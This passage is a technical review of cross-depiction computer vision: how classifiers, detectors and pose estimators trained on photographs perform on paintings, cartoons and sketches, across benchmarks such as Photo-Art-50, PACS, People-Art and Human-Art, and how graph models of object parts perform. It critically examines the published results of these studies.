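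The choice of feature also mattered. With ordinary HOG features, a bag of words fell from 72% accuracy on photographs to 29% on art. A version that computed HOG on a map of the image's edges scored about the same on photographs (70%) but higher on art (40%). DPM, which also uses HOG, scored 68% on art. Cai and colleagues attribute DPM's advantage to its model of how parts are arranged. This is plausible, but DPM also learns from boxes drawn around the objects, which a bag of words does not need.

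### When some of the training images are art

Including a small amount of labelled art in the training set removes most of the drop in accuracy. When trained on a mixture of photographs and artworks, still 30 images per object in total, the CNN classifier scored 96% on photographs and 87% on art. Both scores are within 2 points of those it achieved when trained only on the kind of image it was tested on.

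Sarvadevabhatla, Surya and colleagues (2016), in *SwiDeN*, tried to improve on this with a more elaborate network. A small switch network classifies each image as a photograph or an artwork, then sends it through early layers trained for that type. Both types share the later layers. The switch was right only 84% of the time. SwiDeN scored 91.1% on art, against 89.8% for an ordinary network fine-tuned on the same mixture, and the two were practically equal on photographs.

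Another method, *gradient reversal*, trains a network to name the object while making its features useless for telling art from photographs. It scored 88.5% on art, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, though one might expect it to suit the cross-depiction problem very well.

These scores are not directly comparable with the 2015 scores. Sarvadevabhatla and colleagues criticize the original division into training and test images because it left some objects with more test images than others, so they made new, balanced splits with 60 training images per object, twice as many as before.

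### Adapting a classifier without labelled art

Domain adaptation is meant for cases where labelled art is unavailable, which is often. Cai and colleagues tested methods that had worked well for photographs taken with different cameras. These methods compress each domain's features into a small number of dimensions and then align the two sets of dimensions.

All the adaptation methods lowered accuracy. A simple classifier trained on photographs got 36% of the artworks right without them and between 29% and 32% with them. The compression seems to have caused most of the drop. It reduced accuracy to 30% or 31% on its own, and aligning the dimensions recovered at most a point or two.

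Retraining DPM on its own predictions worked better. The researchers ran the photograph-trained models on the unlabelled artworks and selected about 580 images where the top score was high and clearly above the second-highest. They then added these images to the training set with their predicted labels, about 5% of which were wrong.

It is uncertain how much this helped. Cai and colleagues list 78% for the retrained DPM among their classification results, which would be a gain of 10 points, but the same figure appears among their detection results as a mean average precision. In the journal version of the study, Hall and colleagues give a classification accuracy of 72%, a gain of 4 points, which is probably correct. Even that may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose their thresholds partly by counting the wrong guesses that got through, which requires the labels that the method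 is supposed to do without. In the summary of *Beyond Photo-Domain Object Recognition* (2015), Cai, Wu and Hall say only that the retrained model bridges the gap "to some extent".

### Does style change an image more than the object does?

To explain the results, Cai and colleagues hypothesize that two pictures of the same object in different kinds of depiction usually differ more than two photographs of different objects. If so, a program that compares pictures by appearance will rate a photographed horse as more similar to a photographed giraffe than to a drawn horse.

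They offer two measurements in support. The first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of data have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move apart. It was 0.466 between the photographs and the artworks, but at most 0.292 between pairs of photographic collections that researchers commonly use to test domain adaptation.

For the second, they resized every image to 256 × 256 pixels, reduced the pixel values to the four dimensions along which the images varied most, and averaged the images of each object in each domain. In 67% of comparisons, an object's average was farther from the same object's average in the other domain than from a different object's average in the same domain. This figure would be about 50% if neither style nor object affected the distances.

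A third piece of evidence is unsound. The researchers computed the variance of each set of images along its main direction and concluded that art varies about 1,000 times as much as photographs. But they print values of 2.65 million for photographs and 3,420 for art, which would make photographs 775 times as varied. They may have swapped the two numbers, but a factor of 775 in variance would still mean that one set spreads 28 times as widely as the other, which is hard to believe of pixel values because they have a fixed range. The journal version, published a month later, omits the numbers and describes the idea that art has more varied low-level statistics as untested.

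The distance comparison has a more serious weakness, since four dimensions of raw pixel values probably capture little more than overall brightness and roughly where the image is light or dark. Many drawings have a white background, which alone would separate them from photographs.

A large distance between styles also doesn't have to cause errors. Suppose two features describe each image, one depending only on the object and the other only on the style. Photographed horses lie at (0, 0), photographed giraffes at (2, 0), drawn horses at (0, 5) and drawn giraffes at (2, 5). A photographed horse is then 5 units from a drawn horse and only 2 from a photographed giraffe, as the hypothesis predicts. Yet a classifier that learns from the photographs to divide the animals at 1 on the first feature will also classify every drawing correctly. Accuracy depends on whether style changes the features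 that separate objects, which can't be determined for a CNN from raw pixels. The CNN's 73% on art suggests that its features keep object and style partly separate.

### Searching oil paintings

Photo-Art-50 puts cartoons, children's drawings and paintings into one category, and Cai and colleagues do not report accuracy for each kind. Oil paintings are often closer to photographs than this mixture is. Crowley and Zisserman (2014), in *The State of the Art*, took 8,629 oil paintings from a website of some 210,000 paintings in British collections and searched them for ten kinds of object, including boats, dogs and trains. They left out people because the volunteers who tagged the paintings often did not tag the people in them.

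The researchers trained Fisher vector classifiers on either paintings or PASCAL VOC photographs and had each one rank the 4,301 test paintings. *Precision at 5*, the share of the top five paintings that contain the object, was 0.98 for the classifiers trained on paintings (49 of the 50 top paintings) and 0.66 for those trained on photographs (33 of 50). Mean average precision, which takes account of the whole ranking, fell from 0.59 to 0.36.

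Results for individual objects differ widely from the average. For boats, the top five paintings were all correct whether the classifier had learned from photographs or paintings. Crowley and Zisserman think this is because masts and water appear in both. For cows, precision at 5 fell from 1.00 when the classifier learned from paintings to zero when it learned from photographs. There were 308 photographs and 307 paintings with cows, so a shortage of photographs can't explain the drop.

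Crowley and Zisserman then re-ranked the top 60 paintings for each object by looking for parts in a consistent arrangement. They took 100 distinctive patches, such as a horse's head, from each training photograph and found the best match for each patch in the painting. A painting moved up the list if many of its matches agreed on a single shift and change of size. Precision at 5 rose from 0.66 to 0.82. It rose from 0 to 0.6 for cows and from 0.4 to 1.0 for dogs, whose faces vary less in shape than their bodies. It fell from 1.0 to 0.4 for dining tables, because painters show them from many angles and cover them with things, so few patches line up.

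Two years later, Crowley and Zisserman (2016) repeated the comparison with CNN features in *The Art of Detection*. The best network scored a mean average precision of 75.0% with a classifier trained on paintings and 62.3% with one trained on photographs. The gap was 12.7 points, down from 23 with Fisher vectors. For cows, it was only about 6 points.

Object size explained part of the remaining gap. Sheep had one of the largest gaps, with 68.8% when training on paintings and 48.7% when training on photographs. Sheep in photographs tend to be large and near the camera, while in paintings they are often dots on a hillside. A detector trained only on photographs, which classifies regions instead of the whole picture, scored 70.6% on sheep. Much of the apparent difficulty of recognizing sheep in art therefore came from their small size. The detector also made mistakes, such as confidently labelling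 a dragonfly above a table of fruit as an aeroplane.

### PACS: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches

Researchers studying domain generalization needed a test with several distinct styles, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced PACS in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. The dataset is named after its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It has 9,991 images in seven categories: dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. Researchers train a model on three of the domains and test it on the fourth.

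Li and colleagues found that testing on an unseen domain lowered accuracy by an average of 20.2 points on PACS, compared with 10.0 on VLCS, an earlier benchmark of four photographic collections. They also measured the divergence between domains using CNN features instead of pixels. It averaged 0.85 for PACS and 0.07 for VLCS, according to *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations* (Boulton and Hall, 2019). Artistic styles therefore differ widely in CNN features as well, though this doesn't establish that style affects those features more than the object does.

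Li and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, on the three training domains together, and it averaged 67.1% accuracy. It scored 87.7% when photographs were the unseen domain, but only 54.1% when sketches were. Their own method, which splits the network's weights into a common part and a part for each training domain and uses only the common part on the unseen domain, averaged 69.2%.

Boulton and Hall suspected that such methods addressed the wrong problem. AlexNet's last layer has 4,096 weights for each class. The network multiplies an image's features by each class's weights, adds up the results, and picks the class with the largest total. Training normally adjusts these weights along with the rest. Boulton and Hall instead set them to random numbers and kept them fixed, so that only the earlier layers could learn. Those layers had to produce features that gave the correct class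 the largest total, but the features of images in the same class could otherwise differ as much as their styles required.

This crude change raised average accuracy from 67.7% to 70.0%. MLDG, a method that repeatedly treats one of the training domains as unseen and favours updates that also help on that domain, had the same average. MetaReg, a more complex method, scored 72.6%. Nearly all of the gain from the random layer came from cartoons and sketches, with accuracy on sketches rising from 56.0% to 63.0%. Accuracy on art paintings fell by about a point.

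Boulton and Hall conclude that better ways of comparing features will not solve the problem, because the features themselves depend too much on texture and too little on shape and structure. Their experiment supports only the first claim. They did not measure texture, and they rely on other studies for the second claim. The comparison with plain AlexNet also isn't quite fair, because the networks with a random last layer started from the weights of the already fine-tuned AlexNet. They therefore had a second round of training on the same images, which may explain some of the improvement.

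### PACS scores in 2026

Later results support the doubts about special methods. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) and *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) both still use a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which used the newer network ResNet-50. Plain training averaged 85.5%. Most of the special methods, including MLDG, scored lower, and the best reached 86.3%. A method based on gradient reversal, which had already disappointed on Photo-Art-50, scored 83.6%. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives somewhat different figures, with 83.8% for plain training and 85.5% for Fishr. Replacing AlexNet with a better network thus raised accuracy by about 18 points, compared with a point or two from years of work on training methods.

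The better network helped most on sketches, where plain training gained about 25 points, although they remained the hardest domain:

| Model | Art painting | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, plain training (Li and colleagues) | 63.3% | 63.1% | 87.7% | 54.1% | 67.1% |
| AlexNet, random last layer (Boulton and Hall) | 60.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| ResNet-50, plain training (*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*) | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 85.5% |

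Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*, attribute new record results in domain generalization to vision-language models such as CLIP. Training CLIP further for the task does not always help. *SHED* (2026) notes that CoOp, which uses labelled images to tune the wording of CLIP's prompts, scores lower on PACS than untuned CLIP.

The usual PACS scores understate the gap between photographs and art, because a model tested on sketches has already trained on cartoons and paintings. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-50 trained only on the photographs, and it got 50.9% right. They also adapted this network as new images came in, by recalculating the averages it uses to rescale its features and combining its predictions for each image and its mirror image. The adaptation worked well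 when the images arrived in mixed order or one style at a time. When they arrived sorted by object, accuracy fell to 22.6%, because a batch of almost nothing but horses gives misleading averages. A picture library that files its images by subject could run into this problem.

When a model builds on CLIP, it is no longer clear that any of the four domains is unseen. Chen and colleagues define a version of the task in which a model must recognize new classes in new domains without training images from other domains. But they build on CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs that may well have included sketches, such as sketches of giraffes.

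## People-Art: detecting people across 43 styles

People-Art is a harder test than Photo-Art-50 or PACS because a detector has to find every person in a picture, or recognize that it contains nobody. Most objects in Photo-Art-50 are reasonably large, and PACS only requires naming what a picture shows. Peter Hall's group at Bath released the first version of People-Art in 2015.

Forty-one of its 43 styles are art movements, with images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. The other two are cartoons, which the researchers found through Google, and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. Cai and colleagues give these counts for the first version, and later releases differ slightly:

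| | Images | Images with people | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,627 | 521 | 1,324 |
| Validation | 1,387 | 442 | 1,080 |
| Test | 1,617 | 520 | 1,083 |

About two thirds of the images contain no people, which gives a detector many chances to produce false positives. Scores are therefore not directly comparable with those on the Picasso set.

The dataset has only one class, people, because artists depict them far more often than most other things. Cai and colleagues had trouble finding art with headphones or beer mugs for Photo-Art-50, and those objects appeared in few styles. Choosing people let them cover more styles, but results on People-Art may not hold for other objects.

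Westlake and colleagues acknowledge large omissions from the dataset, which has no African, Babylonian, Chinese or Egyptian art, no stained glass, no photographs of sculptures and no Bayeux Tapestry. In *Human-Art*, Ju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) also object that the dataset's 43 styles overlap, since WikiArt sorts paintings by movement. Neighbouring movements may depict people in much the same way, and a single movement may include both polished portraits and rough sketches.

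### The first scores

In 2015 the deformable part model (DPM) scored 32% AP on the test set. R-CNN scored 26% after fine-tuning on photographs and 40% after fine-tuning on People-Art. Fine-tuning on art instead of photographs therefore raised R-CNN's score by 14 points and put it ahead of DPM.

DPM's lead over the photograph-tuned R-CNN is hard to interpret because Cai and colleagues call their DPM general-purpose without stating which images it was trained on. A year later, Westlake and colleagues listed an almost identical score, 33%, for a DPM trained on People-Art itself. If both papers used the same model, DPM had the advantage of training on art, which the R-CNN lacked. The drop in DPM's score shown in the YOLO paper, from 43% on photographs to 32% on People-Art, would then not measure how well a detector trained on photographs copes with art.

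### How Fast R-CNN scores a region

Westlake and colleagues used Fast R-CNN, which detects people in four steps:

1. Selective search proposes regions of the image that might contain an object.
2. The convolutional layers process the whole image once and produce a set of maps, called channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position.
3. For every proposed region, a pooling layer lays a grid over the matching part of each channel and keeps the highest value in each cell.
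4. The remaining layers turn these values into a score for "person" and four numbers that adjust the edges of the box.

Pooling with two channels and a 2 × 2 grid reduces a region of any size to eight numbers. If one channel responds to faces, the later layers can learn that a high value in an upper cell is better evidence of a standing person than a high value in a lower one.

The researchers used the same three networks as on the Picassos. CaffeNet and VGG1024 have five convolutional layers each, and VGG16 has thirteen. The regions from selective search covered 98% of the people in the test set, so few of the detector's failures occurred because selective search missed a person.

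### Learning from paintings without people

By default, Fast R-CNN trains on regions labeled positive if their IoU with an annotated person is at least 0.5 and negative if it is between 0.1 and 0.5. It ignores regions below 0.1, which is meant to concentrate training on difficult negatives, such as a box around half a person.

On People-Art, this rule excludes most of the artworks. A landscape without people has no annotated boxes, so every region in it has an IoU of 0 and the detector learns nothing from the painting. In paintings with people, the rule also excludes regions that don't overlap a person, such as a dog on the other side of the canvas from its owner.

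Westlake and colleagues removed the lower limit, so that any region with an IoU under 0.5 could be a negative example. AP on the validation set rose for all three networks:

| Network | Default rule | Lower limit removed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 33.7% | 42.5% | 8.8 |
| VGG1024 | 38.4% | 42.6% | 4.2 |
| VGG16 | 43.9% | 50.0% | 6.1 |

They had expected an improvement because the detector could now learn from things that resemble people, such as animals with faces, and from paintings in each style that contain no people. If the training images showed pointillist dots only in and around people, the detector might treat the dots themselves as evidence of a person.

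The experiment does not separate these two explanations. A third, simpler explanation is that most of the validation images contain no people, so a detector trained on such images should make fewer false detections. Reporting the gain separately for images with and without people would help test this, but the study does not do so.

Another change, discarding ambiguous regions with an IoU between 0.4 and 0.6, mostly lowered the scores. Its only benefit was 0.1 points for VGG16 when combined with the new negative examples.

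### Which layers carry over from photographs

The early layers of a CNN usually respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to more complex ones. To find out which layers needed to change for art, Westlake and colleagues froze varying numbers of the first layers at the weights learned from ImageNet and fine-tuned the rest on People-Art.

Freezing the first three or four convolutional layers made no significant difference to accuracy, but accuracy fell rapidly when five or more were frozen. The researchers conclude that the first three or four layers transfer well from photographs to art. This agrees with earlier work on other tasks, which found that the first few layers of a CNN are the most reusable.

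The best number of frozen layers varied between zero and three, even when the same network was trained under different rules. Westlake and colleagues suggest that some of this variation came from randomness in training. Five frozen layers would include every convolutional layer in CaffeNet but fewer than half of those in VGG16, so the result does not show that a fixed proportion of any network is independent of style.

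### Final scores, and what happens without the grid

For the final test, the researchers fine-tuned each network on the training and validation images together. They also trained a version whose pooling layer had a single cell instead of a grid. The cell kept only the highest value of each channel in the region, so the later layers had no information about where in the region a pattern occurred.

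| Network | Tuned on photographs | Tuned on art | Tuned on art, single cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 36% | 46% | 34% |
| VGG1024 | 36% | 51% | 35% |
| VGG16 | 43% | 59% | 40% |

The best score was 59% (given as 58% in the paper's introduction), well above the 45% that YOLO had achieved without training on art. Fine-tuning on art instead of photographs added 10 to 16 points, and Westlake and colleagues conclude that networks trained only on photographs overfit to them.

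Some of this gain may not come from training on art. The paper does not state whether the photograph-tuned networks were also trained with the new rule for negative examples, which alone added 4 to 9 points on the validation set. The art-tuned networks had trained on the same 43 styles that appear in the test, so 59% does not measure performance on an unfamiliar style.

Removing the grid lowered scores by 12 to 19 points. Each network then scored slightly lower than the version that kept the grid and was fine-tuned on photographs. Westlake and colleagues take this as support for the long-standing argument by Hall's group that an object's structure stays the same across styles.

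The result shows that the detector used the layout of features within a region. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on photographs, where removing the grid would probably reduce accuracy too, so we cannot conclude that layout matters more in art than in photographs.

A single cell also makes it harder to place the box, even when the detector recognizes the person. Suppose the face channel reaches 0.9 at a painted head. A region around the head and a region around the whole body then both produce 0.9 for that channel, so the later layers have little information for scoring the larger region higher. Some of the lost points may come from badly placed boxes. Reporting AP at a lower IoU threshold would have helped separate these errors from failures to recognize the person.

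A single cell produces far fewer values than a grid, so the next layer has to be smaller and presumably could not keep its ImageNet weights. The networks without a grid may therefore have started training with worse initial weights.

Every version keeps some structure because the convolutional layers can still detect local arrangements, such as two eyes above a mouth. This may be why VGG16 reached 40% without the grid, the same score R-CNN reached in 2015 after fine-tuning on art.

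### What the detector got wrong

Westlake and colleagues sorted the best detector's errors into two types. A false detection was a localization error if its IoU with a person was between 0.1 and 0.5, and a background error if its IoU was below 0.1. They set the confidence threshold so that the detector returned 1,088 boxes, the number of people to be found. A perfect detector would make no errors at this setting.

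Localization errors were slightly more common than background errors. Most errors among the most confident boxes were localization errors, whereas background errors dominated at low thresholds.

Many badly placed boxes covered several people standing close together, and others left out limbs or the lower torso. A box that covers only the top 45% of a standing figure has an IoU of at most 0.45, so it counts as an error even though the detector has found the person. The researchers attribute these mistakes to the variety of poses in art.

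Several background errors were boxes around other mammals, which also have faces and bodies, and some had no obvious cause. A few background errors may be correct detections. Kadish, Risi and Løvlie (2021), in *Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer*, show examples of their detector finding people whom the People-Art annotators had missed.

### Higher scores since 2016

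Kadish and colleagues beat the 59% record, reaching 68% by training on photographs restyled as paintings. Schneider and Vollmer tested eight detectors that had trained on COCO's photographs before People-Art. All eight scored between 74% and 76% AP50, although the test included difficult figures that Westlake and colleagues had left out. Because the scores were so close despite considerable differences in design, most of the improvement probably came from the stronger underlying networks and initial training on COCO that the detectors shared.

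Adding a second art dataset, PoPArt, raised the best score to 80.5%. The same detector averaged 49.7% over the stricter COCO thresholds, which suggests that many of its boxes did not fit people closely.

GLIP, a detector that matches regions of an image to words, has since done better on the stricter measure without being fine-tuned on People-Art. *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring the National Gallery's collection with GLIP, reports that it scored 56% on the People-Art test set when given only the word "person". The researchers discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.25, which can lower AP but not raise it. The comparison with 49.7% is still approximate, because the two tests may have treated difficult figures differently. GLIP also learned from images paired with text, and some of those images may have been paintings.

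More recent detectors have mostly been tested on other collections. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) reports results for a detector that takes its features from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The detector scored 82.0% AP for people in a set of watercolours, but only 49.8% for cats and 51.0% for dogs.

### Cubism is easier than the High Renaissance

Neither Bath paper breaks down its People-Art scores by style. Schneider and Vollmer do so for PoPArt, which has 2,454 images in 22 styles and 10,749 annotated figures. The table shows selected results for one detector, TOOD, fine-tuned on People-Art. The last two columns use the stricter COCO average.

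| Style | AP50 | AP, all figures | AP, large figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Impressionism | 90.3% | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| Realism | 86.9% | 65.7% | 72.7% |
| Cubism | 83.6% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Ukiyo-e (Japanese prints) | 74.6% | 41.4% | 46.0% |
| Impressionism | 73.7% | 47.3% | 52.0% |
| Romanticism | 49.9% | 30.3% | 43.6% |
| Baroque | 46.1% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Northern Renaissance | 46.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% |
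| High Renaissance | 40.5% | 25.4% | 42.4% |

The detector did twice as well on Cubism as on the High Renaissance, whose figures are far more lifelike. Figure size explains much of the gap. Figures in Cubist paintings tend to fill the canvas, as Ginosar and colleagues noted of Picasso's work, while Renaissance and Baroque paintings often include crowds and distant figures. On the stricter measure, Cubism leads the High Renaissance by 26 points when all figures are counted and by 9 points when only large ones are. Even large figures in a Renaissance painting may overlap, which could account for some of the remaining gap.

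More training on art helped most with difficult compositions. Adding PoPArt's training images raised AP50 by 21 points for Naive Art and 13 for Mannerism, but only 4 for Cubism. High Renaissance paintings remained the hardest, at 48.1%.

The selection of images may make abstract styles look easier than they are. Schneider and Vollmer ran a detector over WikiArt and kept images in which it found at least one person with a probability of 0.5. A cubist painting in which the detector found no people would therefore have been left out. This may help explain why the detector scored a perfect AP50 on Abstract Expressionism, a movement that rarely depicts recognizable people. The 491 test images cover 22 styles, an average of about 22 images each, so small differences between styles mean little.

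### Unfamiliar pictures and crowded pictures

The PoPArt scores come from a detector already trained on art. Human-Art shows more clearly which kinds of picture a detector trained only on photographs fails on. It contains about 123,000 people in 50,000 images, split evenly into 20 categories. Five categories are photographic, including dance and film. The other fifteen include several that People-Art lacks, such as stained glass, reliefs and sculpture.

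Ju and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a successor to Fast R-CNN, after training on COCO alone and again after training on COCO and Human-Art together. These are some of its test scores, averaged over the COCO thresholds:

| Category | Trained on COCO | Trained on COCO and Human-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 2.4% | 55.7% |
| Relief | 4.7% | 33.4% |
| Cartoon | 7.0% | 33.5% |
| Children's drawing | 8.0% | 53.6% |
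| Stained glass | 8.1% | 34.7% |
| Shadow play | 8.2% | 63.7% |
| Mural | 9.3% | 34.5% |
| Oil painting | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Watercolour | 14.2% | 42.2% |
| Digital art | 17.8% | 44.2% |
| Model figures | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| Acrobatics (photographs) | 17.0% | 53.4% |
| Cosplay (photographs) | 31.3% | 56.7% |

Before training on Human-Art, the detector did worst on sketches and reliefs and best, among the artworks, on model figures and digital art. After training, shadow play, sketches and children's drawings went from being among the hardest categories to being some of the easiest. They look nothing like photographs, but their figures often stand out against a plain background, so they are easy to find once a detector has learned their appearance. Murals, stained glass and reliefs improved much less. Their figures are often packed together or hard to separate from their surroundings, so unfamiliarity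 was probably only part of the difficulty.

The detector also did badly on some photographs, so artistic style can't explain all of the low scores. It scored 52.2% on COCO but only 17.0% on photographs of acrobats, who appear in unusual poses, usually against a clean backdrop. Small figures don't explain the low scores either, because people are on average taller relative to the image in Human-Art than in COCO.

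DINO, a transformer detector unrelated to the DINOv2 model in the anagram test, beat Faster R-CNN by 11 points on COCO's photographs, but the two scored almost the same on Human-Art as a whole, at 12.7% and 12.5%. Training on art raised Faster R-CNN's overall Human-Art score to 43.0% and lowered its COCO score by only 0.6 points.

### Locating joints as well as people

A *pose estimator* locates points on the body such as elbows and knees. Its scores are also called AP, but they measure how close the predicted points are to the annotated ones instead of how much two boxes overlap. Many pose estimators first need a detector to put a box around each person, and on art they lose much of their accuracy at this step. In Ju and colleagues' tests, ViTPose, a pose estimator trained on photographs, scored 30.7% on Human-Art with boxes from a detector and 67.5% with correct boxes.

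Even with correct boxes, HRNet, another estimator, scored only 17.2% on shadow play and 44.6% on children's drawings. Training on Human-Art raised these scores to 58.4% and 85.9%. Before this training, HRNet had fairly high confidence on most images, including many where its predictions were poor. This mismatch between confidence and accuracy was worse on art than on photographs.

Training on art can help with photographs too. ED-Pose, which finds people and their joints in one step, gained 0.8 points on COCO after joint training with Human-Art. The gain is small, and a quarter of Human-Art's categories are photographic.

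In *SDPose*, Liang, He and colleagues (2025) built a pose estimator on Stable Diffusion and trained it for the task only on COCO. It scored 71.8% on Human-Art, among the best recent results, and 81.2% on COCO. Sapiens-2B, which has twice as many parameters and specializes in images of people, scored 69.6% on Human-Art and 82.2% on COCO. These results suggest a much smaller gap between photographs and art than in 2023, though ViTPose's 67.5% with correct boxes was already close to these Human-Art scores.

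To measure the effect of learning to generate images, Liang and colleagues trained the same network without that step. Its score fell by about 6 points on COCO but by more than 17 on Human-Art, to 53.8%. Learning to generate images had evidently given the network features especially useful for art.

The researchers also compared Stable Diffusion's features with those of Sapiens-1B, a smaller version of the specialist model. They took 300 photographed people and made three restyled versions of each. Sapiens's features tended to group the pictures by style, whereas Stable Diffusion's separated the styles much less and kept versions of the same person closer together. Cai and colleagues' hypothesis that style changes an image more than the object does therefore fits Sapiens's features better than Stable Diffusion's.

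Liang and colleagues call their results zero-shot because the network had no pose labels for art, but Stable Diffusion was trained on a huge collection of web images that very probably included paintings and cartoons.

Reconstructing a whole body in 3D remains less reliable. *Text-Driven Artistic Staging* (2026) collects poses and lighting from paintings to help people stage 3D scenes. It started with 6,826 paintings in styles chosen as suitable for reconstructing human figures, but only 2,328 (34%) passed its automatic checks. Some failed because the estimated lighting fit poorly, so the share with a usable body pose was probably higher.

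## Graph models that recognize objects by the arrangement of their parts

Westlake and colleagues removed the grid from Fast R-CNN to test an idea that Peter Hall's group at Bath had pursued for nearly ten years. The idea is that a program that models the arrangement of an object's parts should work on styles it has not been trained on, because the marks in a picture vary with the kind of depiction but the spatial relations between the parts mostly stay the same. A drawn eye may be a dot, a cross or a careful ellipse, but it is still usually next to another eye and above a mouth.

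The group usually illustrates the idea with a face. Cai and colleagues show the same parts in two arrangements, only one of which forms a smiling face. Boulton and Hall use a photograph of three foods arranged as a face. People can evidently recognize a face from arrangement alone. But faces have an unusually distinctive layout, and it is less obvious that arrangement is enough to identify an object such as a beer mug.

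### Structure alone

The first version, in *Learning object classes from structure* (Xiao, Song and Hall, 2007), described an image as a hierarchy of regions instead of a collection of small patches. A year later, *Structure Is a Visual Class Invariant* (Xiao, Song and colleagues) proposed that the topology of an object's parts (which parts connect to which) is the same in every depiction.

Researchers began with an informal experiment in which they showed people a child's scribbled face, a clown's face with crosses for eyes, a photograph of a face and a photograph of a car, and asked them to pick the odd one out. Everyone chose the car. This confirms that people recognize all three faces, but not that they do so from the connections between the parts.

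Their program works in four steps:

1. It covers the image with circular patches and repeatedly merges the two most similar neighbours, which produces a tree of ever larger regions.
2. It cuts the tree into objects, and a user touches the one in the foreground. It then divides that object into parts in the same way.
3. It turns the connections between the parts into a list of up to eight numbers.
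4. It compares this list with the lists from the training images and chooses the most probable class.

The third step uses two matrices. *A* records which parts connect, and *D* records how many connections each part has. The list consists of the eigenvalues of *D* + *A*, which don't depend on what the parts look like or where they lie. Suppose a horse's head and four legs each connect only to its body. If every connection counts as 1, the eigenvalues are 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. A cow has the same eigenvalues, and so does a person whose head, arms and legs connect only to the torso.

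With ten training images per class, the program correctly classified 86% to 100% of the test images in each of 12 classes. Horses and cows formed a single class of four-legged animals. The researchers had predicted this, and they argue that a system that always separates horses from cows might never recognize the broader class. Their argument is reasonable for horses and cows, but a method that could also confuse them with people discards too much information.

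*Learning invariant structure for object identification by using graph methods* (2011), the journal version, makes the same claim. Hall and colleagues report that the method exceeded 85% accuracy on 13 classes but reached only about 20% in later tests on a larger dataset. They conclude that structure matters but does not provide enough information by itself.

The later tests covered 20 classes, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. After training on photographs, the method scored 16% on other photographs and 19% to 23% on art, so it lost no accuracy on art. Random guessing would also be equally accurate on both, so stability across depictions is only useful if a method is also reasonably accurate.

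### Adding simple shapes

Wu and Hall ran those later tests in *Modelling Visual Objects Invariant to Depictive Style* (2013) to compare the old method with a richer graph. Artists such as Picasso, who built recognizable objects from circles and squares, had inspired the group to describe each part by a simple shape.

The new program divides an image into nested regions, at about ten levels from coarse to fine. It estimates how likely each region is to be a circle, square, triangle, trapezium, other polygon or none of these. The first five categories, including stretched and slanted versions, account for about 80% of the regions in photographs. Links between regions record the distance and direction from one centre to the other.

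To learn a class, the program looks for a *median graph*, the graph that takes the fewest changes in total to turn into each of the training graphs. It then matches this graph back to the training images and deletes nodes that rarely match, since these probably came from the background. The program assigns a new image to the class whose graph matches it best.

After training on eight or ten photographs per class, the shape graph classified 63% to 64% of artworks correctly, compared with 43% to 47% for a bag of words using SIFT. On photographs, the bag of words did better, with 70% correct against 61% for the shape graph.

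The shape graph seems to have done slightly better on art than on photographs, but the photograph test used only five training images per class. A fairer test also suggests that its accuracy is stable. In that test, both methods trained on five photographs and classified a mixture of photographs and art. The shape graph scored 61% on the mixture, the same as on photographs alone. The bag of words fell from 70% to 54%, which implies about 38% on the artworks if they made up half of the mixture.

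The method's accuracy was still modest, even though Wu and Hall had chosen pictures with uncluttered backgrounds. They acknowledge that it fails when the object is small and its surroundings are complicated. The method also can't model classes whose structure varies widely, such as buildings.

### How the multi-labelled graph works

In *Learning Graphs to Model Visual Objects across Different Depictive Styles* (2014), Wu, Cai and Hall replaced the simple shapes with HOG features and gave each part more than one possible appearance. They argue that no single description can fit a part in every kind of depiction, because photographed eyes and drawn eyes form separate clusters. Averaging the two clusters might produce something that resembles neither.

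The model has eight nodes, one for each part, and joins every pair. That makes 28 pairs, while a deformable part model (DPM) with eight parts has only eight links, each from a part to the root. Training has three stages:

1. An already trained DPM finds eight parts in each training image. The program computes the HOG features of every part, and the distance and direction between every two parts.
2. For each part, k-means clustering divides the features from all the training images into two groups. With mixed training images, these should correspond roughly to photographs and art. The program trains a small classifier for each group, and these two classifiers are the part's *labels*.
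3. A structured support vector machine learns how much each part and each pair should count. It adjusts the weights so that the correct matching of parts in a training image scores higher than incorrect ones.

A person's head should receive a large weight because it is distinctive, whereas an arm is easy to mistake for an animal's foreleg. The head and shoulders as a pair should count for more than the two arms, because arms move freely.

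To find an object in a new image, the program identifies the ten best locations for each part and searches for the combination with the highest score. In slightly simplified notation, the score is

S = Σ<sub>i</sub> β<sub>i</sub> max<sub>p</sub> S<sub>A</sub>(A<sub>ip</sub>, a<sub>π(i)</sub>) + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> β<sub>ij</sub> S<sub>E</sub>(B<sub>ij</sub>, b<sub>π(i)π(j)</sub>)

Here π(i) is the image location matched to part i. S<sub>A</sub> measures how well the features at that location, a<sub>π(i)</sub>, fit the part's label p, written A<sub>ip</sub>. S<sub>E</sub> measures how well the distance and direction between two matched locations, b<sub>π(i)π(j)</sub>, fit the model's B<sub>ij</sub>. The βs are the 64 learned weights, eight for the parts and 56 for the pairs, since the model counts each pair in both directions.

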